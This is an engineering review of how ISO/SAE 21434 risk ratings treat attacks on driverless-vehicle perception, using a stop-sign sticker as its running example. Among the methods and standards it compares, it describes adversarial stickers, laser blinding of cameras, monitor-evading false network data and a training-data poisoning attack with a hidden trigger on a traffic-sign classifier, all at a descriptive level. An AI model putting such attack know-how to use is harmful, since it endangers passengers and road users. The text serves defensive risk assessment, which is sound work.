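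The drawback is that the risk value cannot help a manufacturer decide which of two equally easy attacks to address first when people attempt one far more often. In the formula for misreadings, feasibility partly reflects how many people could place a sticker, but not how many will. Jayaratne and colleagues cite an industry estimate that attackers carry out 95% of automotive cyberattacks remotely. This estimate doesn't measure how hard it is to attach a sticker, so it doesn't justify lowering the sticker's feasibility. It may still justify repairing a network flaw first if both attacks have a risk value of 5.

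### Attacks the car can detect

The risk value also does not reflect whether the car's monitoring would notice an attack. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (Mairaj ud din and Ahmed, 2026) examines this for false data on a vehicle's internal network. The attacker changes the car's measured position in its lane after the sensor has sent it, so this is not a perception attack.

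In a simulated lane change, two attacks designed to avoid detection each pushed the car about 1.25 metres off course, enough to leave its lane, and kept it outside for about 9.2 of the attack's 9.6 seconds. One attack requires confidential design data, while the other requires only recorded network traffic.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
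| With design data | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | Low |
| With recorded traffic | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | High |

Removing the need for design data lowered the total by 13 points and raised the risk value from 3 to 5. Only 7 of those points come from knowledge of the item. If the attack still required a month and an expert, it would score 14, which is medium. The result therefore depends partly on the judgement that an attack that doesn't need design data also needs less time and skill.

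Mairaj ud din and Ahmed then compared these attacks with cruder ones, using seven monitors that each raised false alarms on 1% of normal samples. For each attack, the alarm rate below comes from the monitor that responded to it most often.

| Attack | Highest alarm rate | Risk value | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealthy, with recorded traffic | 2.4% | 5 | 4.91 |
| Stealthy, with design data | 2.2% | 3 | 2.96 |
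| Freezing the measurement | 66.2% | 5 | 2.35 |
| Replaying old measurements | 79.2% | 5 | 1.83 |
| Sending random values | 99.9% | 5 | 1.01 |
| Withholding the measurement | 100% | 5 | 1.00 |

Five of the six attacks have the same risk value, although the monitors almost always notice some of them and hardly ever notice another. To separate them, Mairaj ud din and Ahmed extend a formula from Annex H, *R* = 1 + *I* × *F*, where *I* and *F* are numbers for impact and feasibility:

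*R*<sub>det</sub> = 1 + *I* × *F* × *E*.

*E* is the evasion factor, which is one minus the highest alarm rate. For severe impact and high feasibility, *I* × *F* is 4. For replayed old measurements, the highest alarm rate is 0.792, so the result is 1 + 4 × (1 − 0.792) = 1.83. The standard requires a whole number, so a manufacturer would have to round the result or report it alongside the ordinary risk value.

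With this correction, an alarm counts as if it prevented the damage. When the attacker withheld the measurement, a monitor raised the alarm immediately, but the car still left its lane for 1.02 seconds. The study rates this as severe because it lasted more than a second, yet the adjusted value is the lowest possible. The severity rating is also debatable, because it is based on time outside the lane rather than estimated injuries, and the simulated vehicle weighs 380 kilograms and travels at 20 km/h.

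Applying the formula to sensors would require new measurements, a different way to detect errors, and a much lower limit on false alarms. The monitors in the study detect implausible data on the internal network. A camera that misses a stop sign may still send ordinary messages, so detecting the error would require a comparison with a map or another sensor. At 30 images per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means a false alarm about every three seconds, which is far too often if each alarm makes the car brake.

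A more useful evasion factor would be the share of approaches in which the car does not detect the attack in time to avoid the damage. The alarm rate per image does not measure this, because one early alarm may be enough to stop the taxi at the junction, while a hundred alarms in the last five metres would come too late. The factor would apply only to attacks that the manufacturer has tested, since an attacker who knows about the map check may look for a pattern that passes it. That attack would be a separate attack path, probably with a higher attack-potential score.

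The car's response to an alarm can also create a new damage scenario. Suppose a bright light blinds the taxi's camera, and the taxi detects this every time and stops safely but cannot continue. The severe collision no longer occurs, but the passengers are stranded, which might be a moderate operational impact. At high feasibility, the example matrix gives this a risk value of 3. The detection formula, applied to the original collision, gives 1 and leaves out the stranded passengers.

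## Proposed changes to the rating method

The sticker attack's feasibility rating depends mostly on which attacker the team assumes, and ISO/SAE 21434 does not specify one. The standard also allows a team to rate an attack as difficult without showing that the car resists it. Some researchers have proposed rules to fix these problems, while others have proposed adding new inputs to the score.

### Fixed assumptions and proof of resistance

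Breier and Hou leave the standard's impact levels and risk matrix unchanged. For attack steps that involve hardware, such as extracting a key from a chip, they recommend the attack-potential approach and add rules about the attacker and the evidence.

Under the follower rule, the team rates a step for someone reproducing a known attack, unless evidence shows that an attacker must repeat the development work on every unit. Breier and Hou expect followers to obtain the attack procedures within a vehicle's long service life.

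Under the profile rule, the team rates the window of opportunity for the attacker with the widest access among those who could cause the damage. An owner has an unlimited window, as does an analyst with a spare unit. A workshop has a moderate window, and a stranger who needs access to someone else's car has a difficult one. A remote attacker's window depends on what they can reach over the network.

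Under the no-credit rule, when evidence is missing, the team assumes that the component offers no special resistance and uses low default scores for the attacker's effort. The team can later raise the scores to the levels that new evidence supports.

Breier and Hou define three levels of required evidence. The level depends on the impact and on whether the effect of the attack is "extended", meaning that it reaches other units or defeats a decision that other protections rely on.

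| Level | What can support a claim of resistance | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | A recorded argument | Negligible impact, moderate impact confined to one unit, an attack nobody in scope can carry out, or an easier attack that does the same harm and that the manufacturer cannot remove |
| H1 | A summary of an evaluation by the supplier or a third party | Moderate impact with an extended effect, or major or severe impact confined to one unit |
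| H2 | Test results for production-representative hardware and software that the team can review | Major or severe impact with an extended effect, or any H1 case in which somebody has published a comparable attack |

A description of a countermeasure is not enough for H1 or H2, because it does not show how well the countermeasure works. Breier and Hou cite a chip whose error check could detect a single flipped bit but was ineffective against a laser, which typically flips several neighbouring bits.

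Evidence can change a rating considerably. In one worked example, an attacker tries to recover keys from a gateway unit by measuring its power consumption. The supplier's evaluation summary supports a score of 27, which means very low feasibility and, at severe impact, a risk value of 2. Without the summary, the score defaults to 8, which means high feasibility and a risk value of 5.

### Applying the rules to the sticker

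Although Breier and Hou give no default scores for sensor spoofing, their rules still work for the stop-sign sticker with some changes.

The follower rule needs a different exception for stickers. The team should ask whether the attacker must repeat the development work for each detection model, rather than for each unit as it does for chips. Cars with the same software share a model, so one pattern may work on a whole fleet. A software update could make the pattern fail, so the team would have to check it again after every change to the model.

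None of the five profiles describes a person who walks up to a road sign. The closest is the stranger, but that profile's window of opportunity is rated difficult on the assumption that the attacker needs access to the victim's car. Applying that rating to the black-box developer would raise the score from 11 to 20 and lower the feasibility from high to low. A team should therefore add a passer-by profile with an easy window.

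Breier and Hou's rule on secrecy also works well for attacks on vehicle sensors. They rate knowledge of the item as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information and cannot get it from a spare unit. Without such evidence, the white-box attack that takes a developer up to a month no longer gets 11 points for knowledge, so its score falls from 22 to 11 and its feasibility rises from low to high.

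The sticker attack would probably need H2 evidence. Severe damage confined to one unit normally requires only H1, because the attacker must have had physical access to the affected vehicle, but an attacker using a sticker never touches the car. Published attacks on production sign recognition would also raise H1 to H2 if the taxi's system is comparable. The manufacturer would first have to address the bag over the sign, because that attack is easier and dominates the sticker.

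The table shows how evidence could change the rating. The default in the first row is an estimate modelled on Breier and Hou's scores for followers. The terms of the sum are, in order, time, expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment.

| Evidence about the taxi | Score | Feasibility | Risk value at severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5 | High | 5 |
| Published patterns fail, but an expert can develop a new one within a month | 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11 | High | 5 |
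| An expert needs more than a month, but no secret information | 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 24 | Low | 3 |
| An expert needs more than a month and strictly confidential information | 17 + 6 + 11 + 1 + 0 = 35 | Very low | 2 |

To lower the risk value, the manufacturer would have to show that developing a new pattern takes longer than a month, for example by letting outside experts try for that long. Showing that the published patterns fail is not enough. One team's failure is also limited evidence, since a better team might succeed, and the manufacturer would have to reassess the rating if a new attack were published.

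The tests must also cover the asset being assessed. A supplier's report on single camera frames is weak evidence about the tracked object list, because the tracker can compensate for missed frames. A data sheet that describes a lidar's pulse randomization would receive no credit until someone measured how well the lidar resists the attack in question.

The no-credit rule can rate untested attacks too high. When Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on production cars, the attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations, yet the rule would have given all 30 a high feasibility rating beforehand. Breier and Hou cannot rule out such errors for hardware either, because the ten published attacks they used to check their method had all succeeded. For a severe damage scenario, however, a rating that is too high leads to a test, whereas one that is too low may leave the attack unexamined.

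### TARA 2.0 for driverless vehicles

In *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods neglect the absence of a human driver, concerns about data-driven decisions and the subjectivity of experts. They developed their method in ULTIMO, an EU-funded project on automated public transport. The method targets levels 4 and 5 on SAE's scale of driving automation, at which vehicles drive themselves under defined conditions (level 4) or everywhere (level 5). Level 3 vehicles still need a person who can take over.

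*An Enhanced Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, 2024) adds the automation level to the five attack-potential factors and scores each of the six from 0 to 3.

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 month | Up to 6 months | Up to 3 years | Over 3 years |
| Expertise | Layman | Proficient | Expert | Multiple experts |
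| Knowledge of the item | Public | Restricted | Confidential | Strictly confidential |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | Easy | Moderate | Difficult |
| Equipment | Standard | Specialized | Bespoke | Multiple bespoke |
| Automation level | Level 5 | Level 4, remote operator | Level 4, operator on board | Level 3 |

A lower sum means an easier attack. Sums of 0 or 1 give "critical" feasibility, a level above high that is not in ISO/SAE 21434. Sums of 2 or 3 are high, 4 to 7 medium, 8 to 10 low, and 12 or more very low. The table has no level for a sum of 11.

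The four sticker attackers from the attack-potential example would score as follows.

| Attacker | Level 5 | Level 4, remote operator | Level 4, operator on board | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 1, critical | 2, high | 3, high | 4, medium |
| Black-box developer, up to one month | 3, high | 4, medium | 5, medium | 6, medium |
| White-box developer, up to one month | 6, medium | 7, medium | 8, low | 9, low |
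| White-box developer, up to six months | 7, medium | 8, low | 9, low | 10, low |

With a remote operator, the black-box developer's rating falls from high to medium. But an operator can only reduce the attack's impact, by preventing the crash, and does not make the sticker any harder to design or attach. The credit for an operator is also the same for every attack on a given vehicle, although an operator's chance to help depends on the attack. A remote operator may be able to bring the taxi to a safe stop if the camera is blinded and reports a fault, but has only seconds to react, with no warning, when the stop sign is missing from the object list.

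For impact, TARA 2.0 rates each attack path separately instead of each damage scenario. It uses the formula

*I* = *w*<sub>s</sub>*i*<sub>s</sub> + *w*<sub>f</sub>*i*<sub>f</sub> + *w*<sub>o</sub>*i*<sub>o</sub> + *w*<sub>p</sub>*i*<sub>p</sub>,

where the subscripts stand for safety, financial, operational and privacy impact. Each *i* is 0, 1, 10 or 100, from negligible to severe, and each weight *w* is between 0 and 10. Experts choose the first three weights for each path, so a severe safety impact can add anything from 0 to 1,000 to the sum. Two teams that agree on the injuries could still get very different results.

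Proposed changes that address data-driven driving mainly improve privacy analysis. Benyahya and colleagues combine STRIDE with LINDDUN, a checklist of privacy threats, and derive the privacy weight from how sensitive the data are, how easily someone could link them to a person and which protections exist. This is useful for a taxi that records its passengers' journeys but does little for the sticker attack, because no factor describes how easily a trained model misreads an image.

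The method adds an objectivity index *O* to show how far a result depends on opinion. *O* is the mean of four ratings between 0 and 1, which the experts give for their own certainty, the extent of peer review, the use of measurable tools and their impartiality. In the published example, the team rated its impartiality at only 0.5 because the experts came from vehicle manufacturers.

This index does not measure disagreement between teams. Two teams that enter 0.9 for certainty, 1 for peer review and 0.5 for the other two values both get an index of 0.725, even if one assumes a follower and rates the feasibility of the sticker attack as high while the other assumes a six-month white-box project and rates it as low.

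The method plots each attack in three dimensions by its impact (*I*), feasibility sum and index (*O*), and gives priority to attacks with a high impact, a low sum and a high index. Uncertainty therefore lowers an attack's priority, whereas missing evidence keeps the rating high under Breier and Hou's no-credit rule. The no-credit rule is safer for perception attacks because experts are likely to be least certain about the attacks nobody has tested on the car.

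### Earlier methods with controllability and observation

Attempts to include the reaction of a driver or a driving system began before TARA 2.0. *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 publications in detail and noted that controllability remained an optional factor. EVITA had included it, but only for vehicles up to level 2, in which a driver is always present.

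*SARA*, a 2018 framework from a team led by Monteuuis, introduced a "driving system observation" metric for automated vehicles and made the attacker part of the attack tree. The team demonstrated it on vehicle tracking and on a failure of comfortable emergency braking. If observation means the system's ability to notice that something is wrong, a taxi with a single camera and no map would have trouble noticing the sticker but would notice a blinded camera more easily. The metric is an early version of the idea behind detection-conditioned risk, which lowers the risk value of attacks that the car's monitors catch.

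*TARA+* (2019) includes controllability in the impact calculation. The method was designed for level 3 and bases controllability on whether the driver, the automated system or both can control the effects of an attack. Its analysis covers changes to road infrastructure, so an altered stop sign is within its scope. An alert driver in a level 3 car could therefore lower the impact rating and with it the risk value, as in the earlier example of a car with driver assistance.

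Benyahya and colleagues object in the TARA 2.0 paper that this approach depends on a driver and therefore excludes levels 4 and 5. That is only partly true, since *TARA+* also considers control by the system. A driverless taxi that slows down when its map and camera disagree could therefore receive credit. This credit fits better in the impact rating than in the feasibility rating, because applying the sticker takes the same effort whoever is on board. The manufacturer would still need evidence that the driver or the system reacts in time.

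### The risks of neural-network limitations

The methods above are based on who attacks and who can intervene. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, April 2026) starts instead from the weaknesses of the neural networks that interpret camera images. It combines a TARA with the hazard analysis and risk assessment from ISO 26262. Both analyses use the same item definition, which covers a camera-based perception module in a level 3 or 4 vehicle.

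The team examined five limitations and rated nine threat scenarios.

| Limitation | Example of an attack | Risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization: the network fails on unfamiliar input | Placing an object that did not occur in training in front of the car | High, high |
| Efficiency: the network needs a lot of computing power | Changing the scene rapidly to slow perception | Medium, low |
| Explainability: nobody can easily trace a decision | Causing errors that are hard to investigate | Medium |
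| Plausibility: the network accepts impossible results | Inserting an object with an unrealistic shape | Medium |
| Robustness: small changes cause errors | Placing a crafted object, poisoning the training data, or attaching a sticker to a vehicle | High, high, high |

In the sticker scenario, the network fails to detect a vehicle and treats the road as empty. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the impact as high because of the potential crash, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker needs physical proximity. By the same reasoning, the stop-sign sticker would have medium feasibility. If "high" impact corresponds to "severe", the example matrix gives a risk value of 4.

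The reason for the medium rating is weak because it repeats the attack-vector approach's assumption that getting close is hard. Anyone can get close to a sign on a public road. The two generalization attacks are also rated medium for feasibility, on the grounds of "rare input". Rarity matters for accidental failures, but an attacker can choose a rare input.

The categories can still help a team find threats. An analyst using them will ask what happens if someone puts an unfamiliar object on the road, which a search along the car's data connections could miss. They also show that one improvement, such as a check for implausible objects, may reduce both accidental and deliberate errors. The ratings deserve less weight. Pavlitska and colleagues call them subjective because they relied on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider group of experts.

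### Measuring a poisoning attack

Measurement could replace some of the judgement in the rating method. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, attacked a traffic-sign classifier and recorded both the damage and the effort. They manipulated half of the training set so that the network learned a hidden trigger along with the signs, and chose one class as the target for the manipulated images.

Accuracy fell from 94% with the original data to 6% with the poisoned data. Precision, recall and the F1 score, three related measures of classification quality, fell from between 94% and 96% to 1% or 2%. To calculate the damage, Schröder and Breier subtract each result from 1 and add the differences. With their figures, this gives

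0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89.

They report 4.62, which cannot be right, since four such differences cannot add up to more than 4.

They describe the attack with four values that the analyst has to interpret separately. One is the damage, and the other three measure effort:

- 21 attack steps, of which 10 concern the attacker's knowledge, 6 the goal and 5 the choice of target
- 1,037 seconds, or about 17 minutes, for training the network and carrying out the attack
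- 9% of the processor's capacity and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory

Schröder and Breier found no sound way to combine seconds, memory and steps into one number for effort, but ISO/SAE 21434 requires a single feasibility rating. The points in the attack-potential approach depend on an unstated judgement about how many weeks of work equal one level of expertise. Keeping the values separate makes that judgement explicit, but analysts must still make it to produce the single rating.

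The measurements also leave out the hardest part of many poisoning attacks, getting the images into the manufacturer's training data. Suppose a proficient attacker uses an ordinary computer for less than a day. If the training data are strictly confidential and difficult to reach, the attack might score 0 + 3 + 11 + 10 + 0 = 24, which is low feasibility. If the manufacturer trains on a public collection to which anyone can contribute, it might score 0 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4, which is high. The 17 minutes are the same in both cases. Pavlitska and colleagues rate poisoning as highly feasible because injection is easy, but it is easy only in the second case.

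A sticker attack exploits a weakness that the finished model already has, whereas poisoning changes the model before the car is on the road. The sticker attack requires only a suitable pattern and a sign, while poisoning requires access to the training data but can affect every car with that model. They also need different defences, because checking the training data for manipulation does not stop a sticker designed for a clean model. An attacker can combine the two by using a sticker as the hidden trigger, in which case the analyst would list the poisoning as an earlier step in the attack path.

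It would be worthwhile to measure a sticker attack in the same way, but with different quantities. The damage could be the share of approaches in which the taxi fails to stop, and the time should include developing the pattern as well as computing it. Counting steps is less useful because attaching a sticker would count as much as designing one. The number of steps also depends on how a team divides the work. The attack path for the stop sign has five steps for a developer and two for a follower, but a team could easily divide the same work into ten.

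### Repeatability, evidence and trials

| Proposal | Agreement between analysts | Evidence for the rating | Fit with ISO/SAE 21434 | Demonstrated on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and Hou | Fixed rules for choosing the attacker | Argument, documents or tests, depending on the level | Keeps the scales and matrix | A representative gateway design |
| TARA 2.0 | Experts choose weights and rate their own objectivity | Expert judgement, supported by tools | Adds a factor and a fifth feasibility level | A representative level 4 design |
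| *SARA* | Depends on how analysts judge observation | Expert judgement | Predates the standard | Two use cases |
| *TARA+* | Depends on how analysts judge controllability | Expert judgement | Predates the standard, but controllability can inform the impact rating | Two automated driving functions |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Ratings from one team | Short reasons | Uses three levels instead of four | A generic camera system |
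| Schröder and Breier | Time and computing power are measurable, but steps depend on the analyst | Results of an attack | Gives no feasibility rating | One small classifier |

Breier and Hou's rules are the most likely to get analysts to agree, because they remove the choice between rating a first attacker and rating a follower, which could move the sticker's rating from very low to high. Breier and Hou have not measured whether analysts who follow the rules agree, and they leave a study with independent teams to future work. The rules are also the easiest to fit into an existing TARA. Their main drawback is the testing, but they never require testing if the impact is negligible, or moderate and confined to one unit.

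The other proposals are better suited to supplying inputs than to replacing the score. A team could use Pavlitska and colleagues' categories to look for threats, and *TARA+* to justify an impact rating that takes the driver into account. Measurements like those of Schröder and Breier could support the score for elapsed time.

None of these demonstrations used a production vehicle. The closest is *Symbiotic Analysis of Security Assessment and Penetration Tests* (Benyahya, Bergerat and colleagues, 2023), which applied the standard's unmodified method to a real level 4 shuttle in Geneva. The shuttle carried up to 15 passengers at an average of 18 km/h, with a safety operator on board. The assessment included its lidar and cameras among the assets and identified 27 threat scenarios.

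They then attacked the stationary shuttle's satellite positioning and mobile connection with a radio device that cost 520 Swiss francs. They chose these attacks because the equipment was cheap and the attacker could stay out of sight. They did not test the lidar or the cameras.

The later evaluation of TARA 2.0 compared this assessment of the real shuttle with the new method's results for a reference design. Both the method and the vehicle differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in results came from the method.

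## From risk value to design requirement, test or accepted risk

Once the team has a risk value for the stop-sign sticker attack, it must decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. Grimm explains in *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring* (2026) that reducing a risk produces a cybersecurity goal, which engineers refine into requirements. Sharing or retaining it produces a cybersecurity claim, and the design can stay as it is.

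### Four treatments for one sticker

The manufacturer could avoid the risk by keeping the driverless taxi away from every junction where only the camera can detect that it must stop. This works as long as the taxi locates itself correctly, so the team has to add false satellite positioning to its list of threats. To address a false speed limit, the manufacturer could display the limit that the camera reads but use the limit from a map to control speed.

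The manufacturer could reduce the risk by adding the stop sign to the taxi's map. A second camera would be a weaker check than the map because it would record the same sticker, and one of the attacks that Kühr and colleagues reviewed works against several cameras at once. They found no research devoted to defences in the physical world, and they consider the security benefit of digital signalling units underexplored.

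Sharing a risk usually means a contract with a supplier or an insurer. Insurance pays for a wrecked car but does not make the collision less severe for the people in it. A manufacturer might also rely on the road authority to remove stickers from signs. If the authority has agreed to inspect the signs every week, the two parties share the risk. Without such an agreement, the manufacturer retains the risk on the assumption that somebody will clean the signs.

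If the manufacturer retains the sticker risk, its claim could read, "No published pattern makes this version of the taxi miss a stop sign, and developing a new one takes more than a month and strictly confidential information." This wording is useful because someone can later check whether it is still true.

### A treatment threshold of 3

Breier and Hou report that companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. With that threshold, whether the sticker affects the taxi's design depends on which attacker the analyst chooses.

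| | Risk value 2 | Risk value 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | White-box developer who needs up to six months | Follower with a pattern that works |
| Decision | Retain | Reduce |
| Record | Claim about the effort an attacker needs | Goal: the taxi stops at the junction even if somebody has altered the sign |
| Design | No change | Map entry for the sign, and a lower speed wherever map and camera disagree |
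| Testing | None for this attack | Drives past altered signs, including some with an outdated map |
| In service | Watch for publications that contradict the claim | Watch for new attacks and repeat the tests after each change to the model |

The standard exempts only risks with a value of 1 from its detailed development requirements. But a manufacturer that retains a risk with a value of 2 has no cybersecurity goal from which to derive requirements, so the practical difference is small.

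In Breier and Hou's gateway example, the attack-vector approach gave all seven physical attack paths a risk value of 1 or 2, so a company with this threshold would have derived no requirements from them.

### A measured defence against blinding

High-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging is one of the few camera defences in this literature with a measured result. An HDR camera can take several pictures with different exposures and merge them. The short exposures preserve detail in areas that a long exposure would turn completely white.

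Kühr and colleagues placed a real stop sign 10 metres from a small camera connected to a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer. The hardware cost about $70. They put a commercial laser rangefinder directly below the sign, pointed it at the camera, and ran a general-purpose object detector on the images. The detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1.

| Object | No laser | Laser, HDR off | Laser, HDR on |
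|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.9996 | Not detected | 0.9895 |
| Building reported as a train | Not reported | 0.9923 | 0.9672 |

With HDR, the stop sign reappeared, but the detector still reported a train that did not exist. The sign probably reappeared because HDR greatly reduced the overexposed area in the green and blue channels, though less so in red, the colour of the laser. A bright white light might therefore be harder to counter.

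This is one scene with a stationary camera, so it is weak evidence about a moving car. HDR can also blur or distort fast-moving objects. On this camera, HDR images had a quarter of the pixels of full-resolution images, which makes distant signs harder to recognize.

The missing sign and the false train belong to separate threat scenarios, and HDR does not justify a lower rating for the false train. For the missing sign, the team should drop the attack path that uses this laser and rate the one that uses the easiest light that still works. An attack by a layman with a rangefinder and an easy window of opportunity scores 1. If HDR forces the attacker to become proficient and use a specialized lamp, the score rises to 3 + 1 + 4 = 8. The attack is then harder, but its feasibility is still rated high, so the risk value does not change.

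The impact rating should change only if the attack still works but does less harm. Suppose the taxi approaches at 30 mph and the laser hides the sign until HDR lets the taxi find it at 10 metres. Braking at 6 m/s², the taxi would reach the stop line at about 17 mph. If the team expects the victims of the slower collision to survive, the safety impact falls from severe to major and the risk value from 5 to 4.

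HDR is already common in automotive image sensors. If the taxi's camera has it, the original feasibility rating should take it into account, and the team cannot count it again as a new control.

### Why physical attacks get low assurance levels

For each risk it decides to reduce, the manufacturer also has to decide how thoroughly to engineer and check the solution. Annex E of the standard offers cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) for this, from CAL1 to CAL4. As Wooderson explains, each cybersecurity goal has a CAL, and the requirements derived from the goal inherit it. If a control unit has to meet several requirements, its developers work to the highest CAL among them.

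The example in Annex E derives the CAL from the impact and the attack vector. According to Breier and Hou, a physical attack gets CAL1 if the impact is moderate or major and CAL2 if it is severe. These are the lowest levels for each impact.

The attack vector can therefore distort how a team treats the risk from a sticker, even after the team has stopped using the vector to rate feasibility. A team might score the follower's effort, get a risk value of 5 and decide to add a map check. If it then labels the sticker "physical" to find the CAL, the map check gets CAL2, and its developers may do less testing than a risk value of 5 would warrant.

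The reason for using the vector is its stability. Lightman explains in *Overview of PAS 8475* that a CAL should rest on stable factors because risk can change over time. The effort an attack takes may fall as soon as the attack is published, whereas a cellular connection remains a network interface for the life of the car. A project could hardly change its development process every time a paper appeared. The vector label for a sticker attack is just as stable, but it gives almost no information about the danger.

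### What PAS 8475 changes

ISO/SAE PAS 8475 develops the CAL concept further and introduces targeted attack feasibility (TAF). It was apparently still unpublished in early December 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a draft dated July 2026 in its catalogue entry *Road vehicles* (2026). The details below come from presentations about earlier drafts, so the final text may differ.

The drafts reduce the four levels to three: basic, intermediate and advanced. According to Lightman, teams at higher levels perform more activities, in more depth and more formally, and the people involved are more independent. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) gives examples for testing. A team can add breadth with penetration tests, fuzz tests (which feed a program large amounts of malformed input) or static analysis of the code. It can add depth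 by deriving test cases from boundary values or from experience of likely errors, as well as from the requirements.

Most of these methods suit the software around a detector better than the detector itself. Fuzz testing may find a message that crashes the camera unit, but it is unlikely to find a pattern that makes the detector miss a stop sign. A manufacturer that wants its CAL to matter for perception attacks would have to add its own methods, such as driving past printed patterns at several distances.

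Wooderson also proposes using the CAL to decide who performs the cybersecurity assessment. CAL1 would not require an assessment. At CAL2, the assessor could not report to the same direct superior as the people who did the work, and at CAL3 the assessor would have to come from outside their department.

In *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS, & PWI 8477 V&V*, Krzeszewski (2024) says that CALs affect product development, validation and some of the concept work, but not the TARA or the monitoring of vehicles in service. A higher CAL therefore leads to better testing of the map check, but not to closer review of the feasibility rating used to decide whether the taxi needed that check.

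Wooderson's draft lets a team consider further stable factors, such as exposure and the operational environment, if it justifies them. This could help with cameras, because anyone on the street can put something in front of one. His examples, however, concern how well a gateway separates a control unit from units with an internet connection. In a later presentation, he again names only impact and attack vector as inputs.

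### What TR 8477 adds on testing

ISO/SAE TR 8477, published in November 2026, gives guidance and sets no requirements. Wooderson describes the verification and validation requirements in ISO/SAE 21434 as very high-level, and says that TR 8477 was meant to explain the objectives of testing without prescribing solutions. It was meant to refer readers to SAE International's *Cybersecurity Testing, Verification, and Validation Methods* (2025) for methods.

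Krzeszewski's outline from December 2024 relates verification to the cybersecurity requirements and validation to the goals and claims. For the taxi, verification could show that the software slows the car when the map and camera disagree, while validation would show that the complete taxi stops at the junction when somebody has altered the sign. The outline also includes confirming that assumptions hold, which matters for a retained risk because a claim about the attacker's effort is an assumption that a team can test.

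### A target for the sticker

A CAL describes how carefully a team works, but not how strong its controls have to be. TAF sets that strength by specifying the attack feasibility rating that should remain once the controls are in place. In Krzeszewski's account, TAF 1 means medium feasibility, TAF 2 low and TAF 3 very low. The drafts put TAF in an informative annex, so a manufacturer could follow PAS 8475 without using TAF.

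Its main purpose is communication with suppliers. In Lightman's example, a customer orders a component that will sit behind a secure gateway and sets TAF 1 for its communication path. The supplier then knows how much resistance to provide, and the customer does not have to reveal the whole item's architecture.

An earlier idea was to tie the levels to technologies. In *From TARA to Test*, Marksteiner, Schmittner and colleagues give the example of a cryptographic hash for TAF 1, symmetric encryption for TAF 2 and asymmetric encryption for TAF 3. They warn that such assignments may become obsolete and suggest defining the levels by the expertise, equipment and time an attacker needs, although this is more subjective. A sign detector has no comparable ranking of established techniques, so attacker effort is the only practical basis for its levels.

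The treatment threshold determines which TAF the manufacturer needs. To bring the risk value below 3 in the example matrix, a threat scenario with moderate impact needs TAF 1, one with major impact needs TAF 2, and one with severe impact needs TAF 3. A target for the stop-sign sticker could therefore read:

> TAF 3: An expert with public knowledge, standard equipment and easy access to the sign needs more than six months to produce a sticker that makes the taxi drive through the junction.

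This attacker scores 19 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 26, which is very low feasibility. If the expert needed only between one and six months, the total would be 24, and the risk value would stay at 3.

A test can disprove this target but cannot confirm it. If a hired team produces a working sticker in three weeks, the score is 11 and the taxi has missed the target by three levels. If the team fails for six months, that is only limited evidence that the taxi meets the target. By then the manufacturer may also have retrained the detector, so the result would apply to a model that is no longer in the car.

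More test drives do not solve this problem. If the taxi stops on all of 300 independent approaches to one sticker, the manufacturer can be about 95% confident that this sticker prevents a stop less than 1% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But that result does not limit how often a sticker that nobody has designed yet could succeed.

The supplier of the detector cannot verify the target alone, because whether the taxi stops also depends on the tracker, the map and the brakes. The manufacturer could test the complete taxi and give the supplier a narrower target, such as the effort needed to hide a sign from the detector over the last 45 metres.

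A target is easier to verify when the attack path includes an ordinary intrusion. With a map entry for the stop sign, the attacker has to alter the sign and also falsify either the map or the taxi's position, and security testers have established ways of attempting either falsification. However, the map does not guarantee TAF 3. If an expert could prepare the sticker and a false position signal within a month, with standard equipment and a moderate window of opportunity, the score would be 4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 14, which gives medium feasibility (TAF 1) and a risk value of 4. The taxi's positioning would then need its own protection.

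### Re-rating after a new publication

Suppose the manufacturer retained the sticker risk at a value of 2 because an attacker would need six months and white-box access to develop the sticker, which gives a score of 35. If somebody then publishes a printable pattern that works on the taxi, an attacker who copies it scores only 1. The feasibility rises from very low to high, and the risk value rises to 5 without any change to the car.

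The manufacturer must be able to notice this. ISO/SAE 21434 requires cybersecurity monitoring, in which a company selects information sources and defines triggers such as keywords. According to Grimm, the external sources that the standard suggests include researchers, suppliers, customers and governments, and the internal ones include past analyses and repair data. In an industry survey he cites, companies relied mainly on external sources in 2024, especially vulnerability databases and suppliers. A new sticker pattern is more likely to appear first in a conference paper than in either of these. For a perception system, the triggers should therefore include the names of the sensors and of any public detectors that behave like the manufacturer's own.

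Information that proves relevant becomes a cybersecurity event. The company evaluates the event for weaknesses and analyses whether an attacker could exploit any it finds. If so, the company assesses the risk and selects a remedy. For the new pattern, most of this work is printing the pattern and driving the taxi past it.

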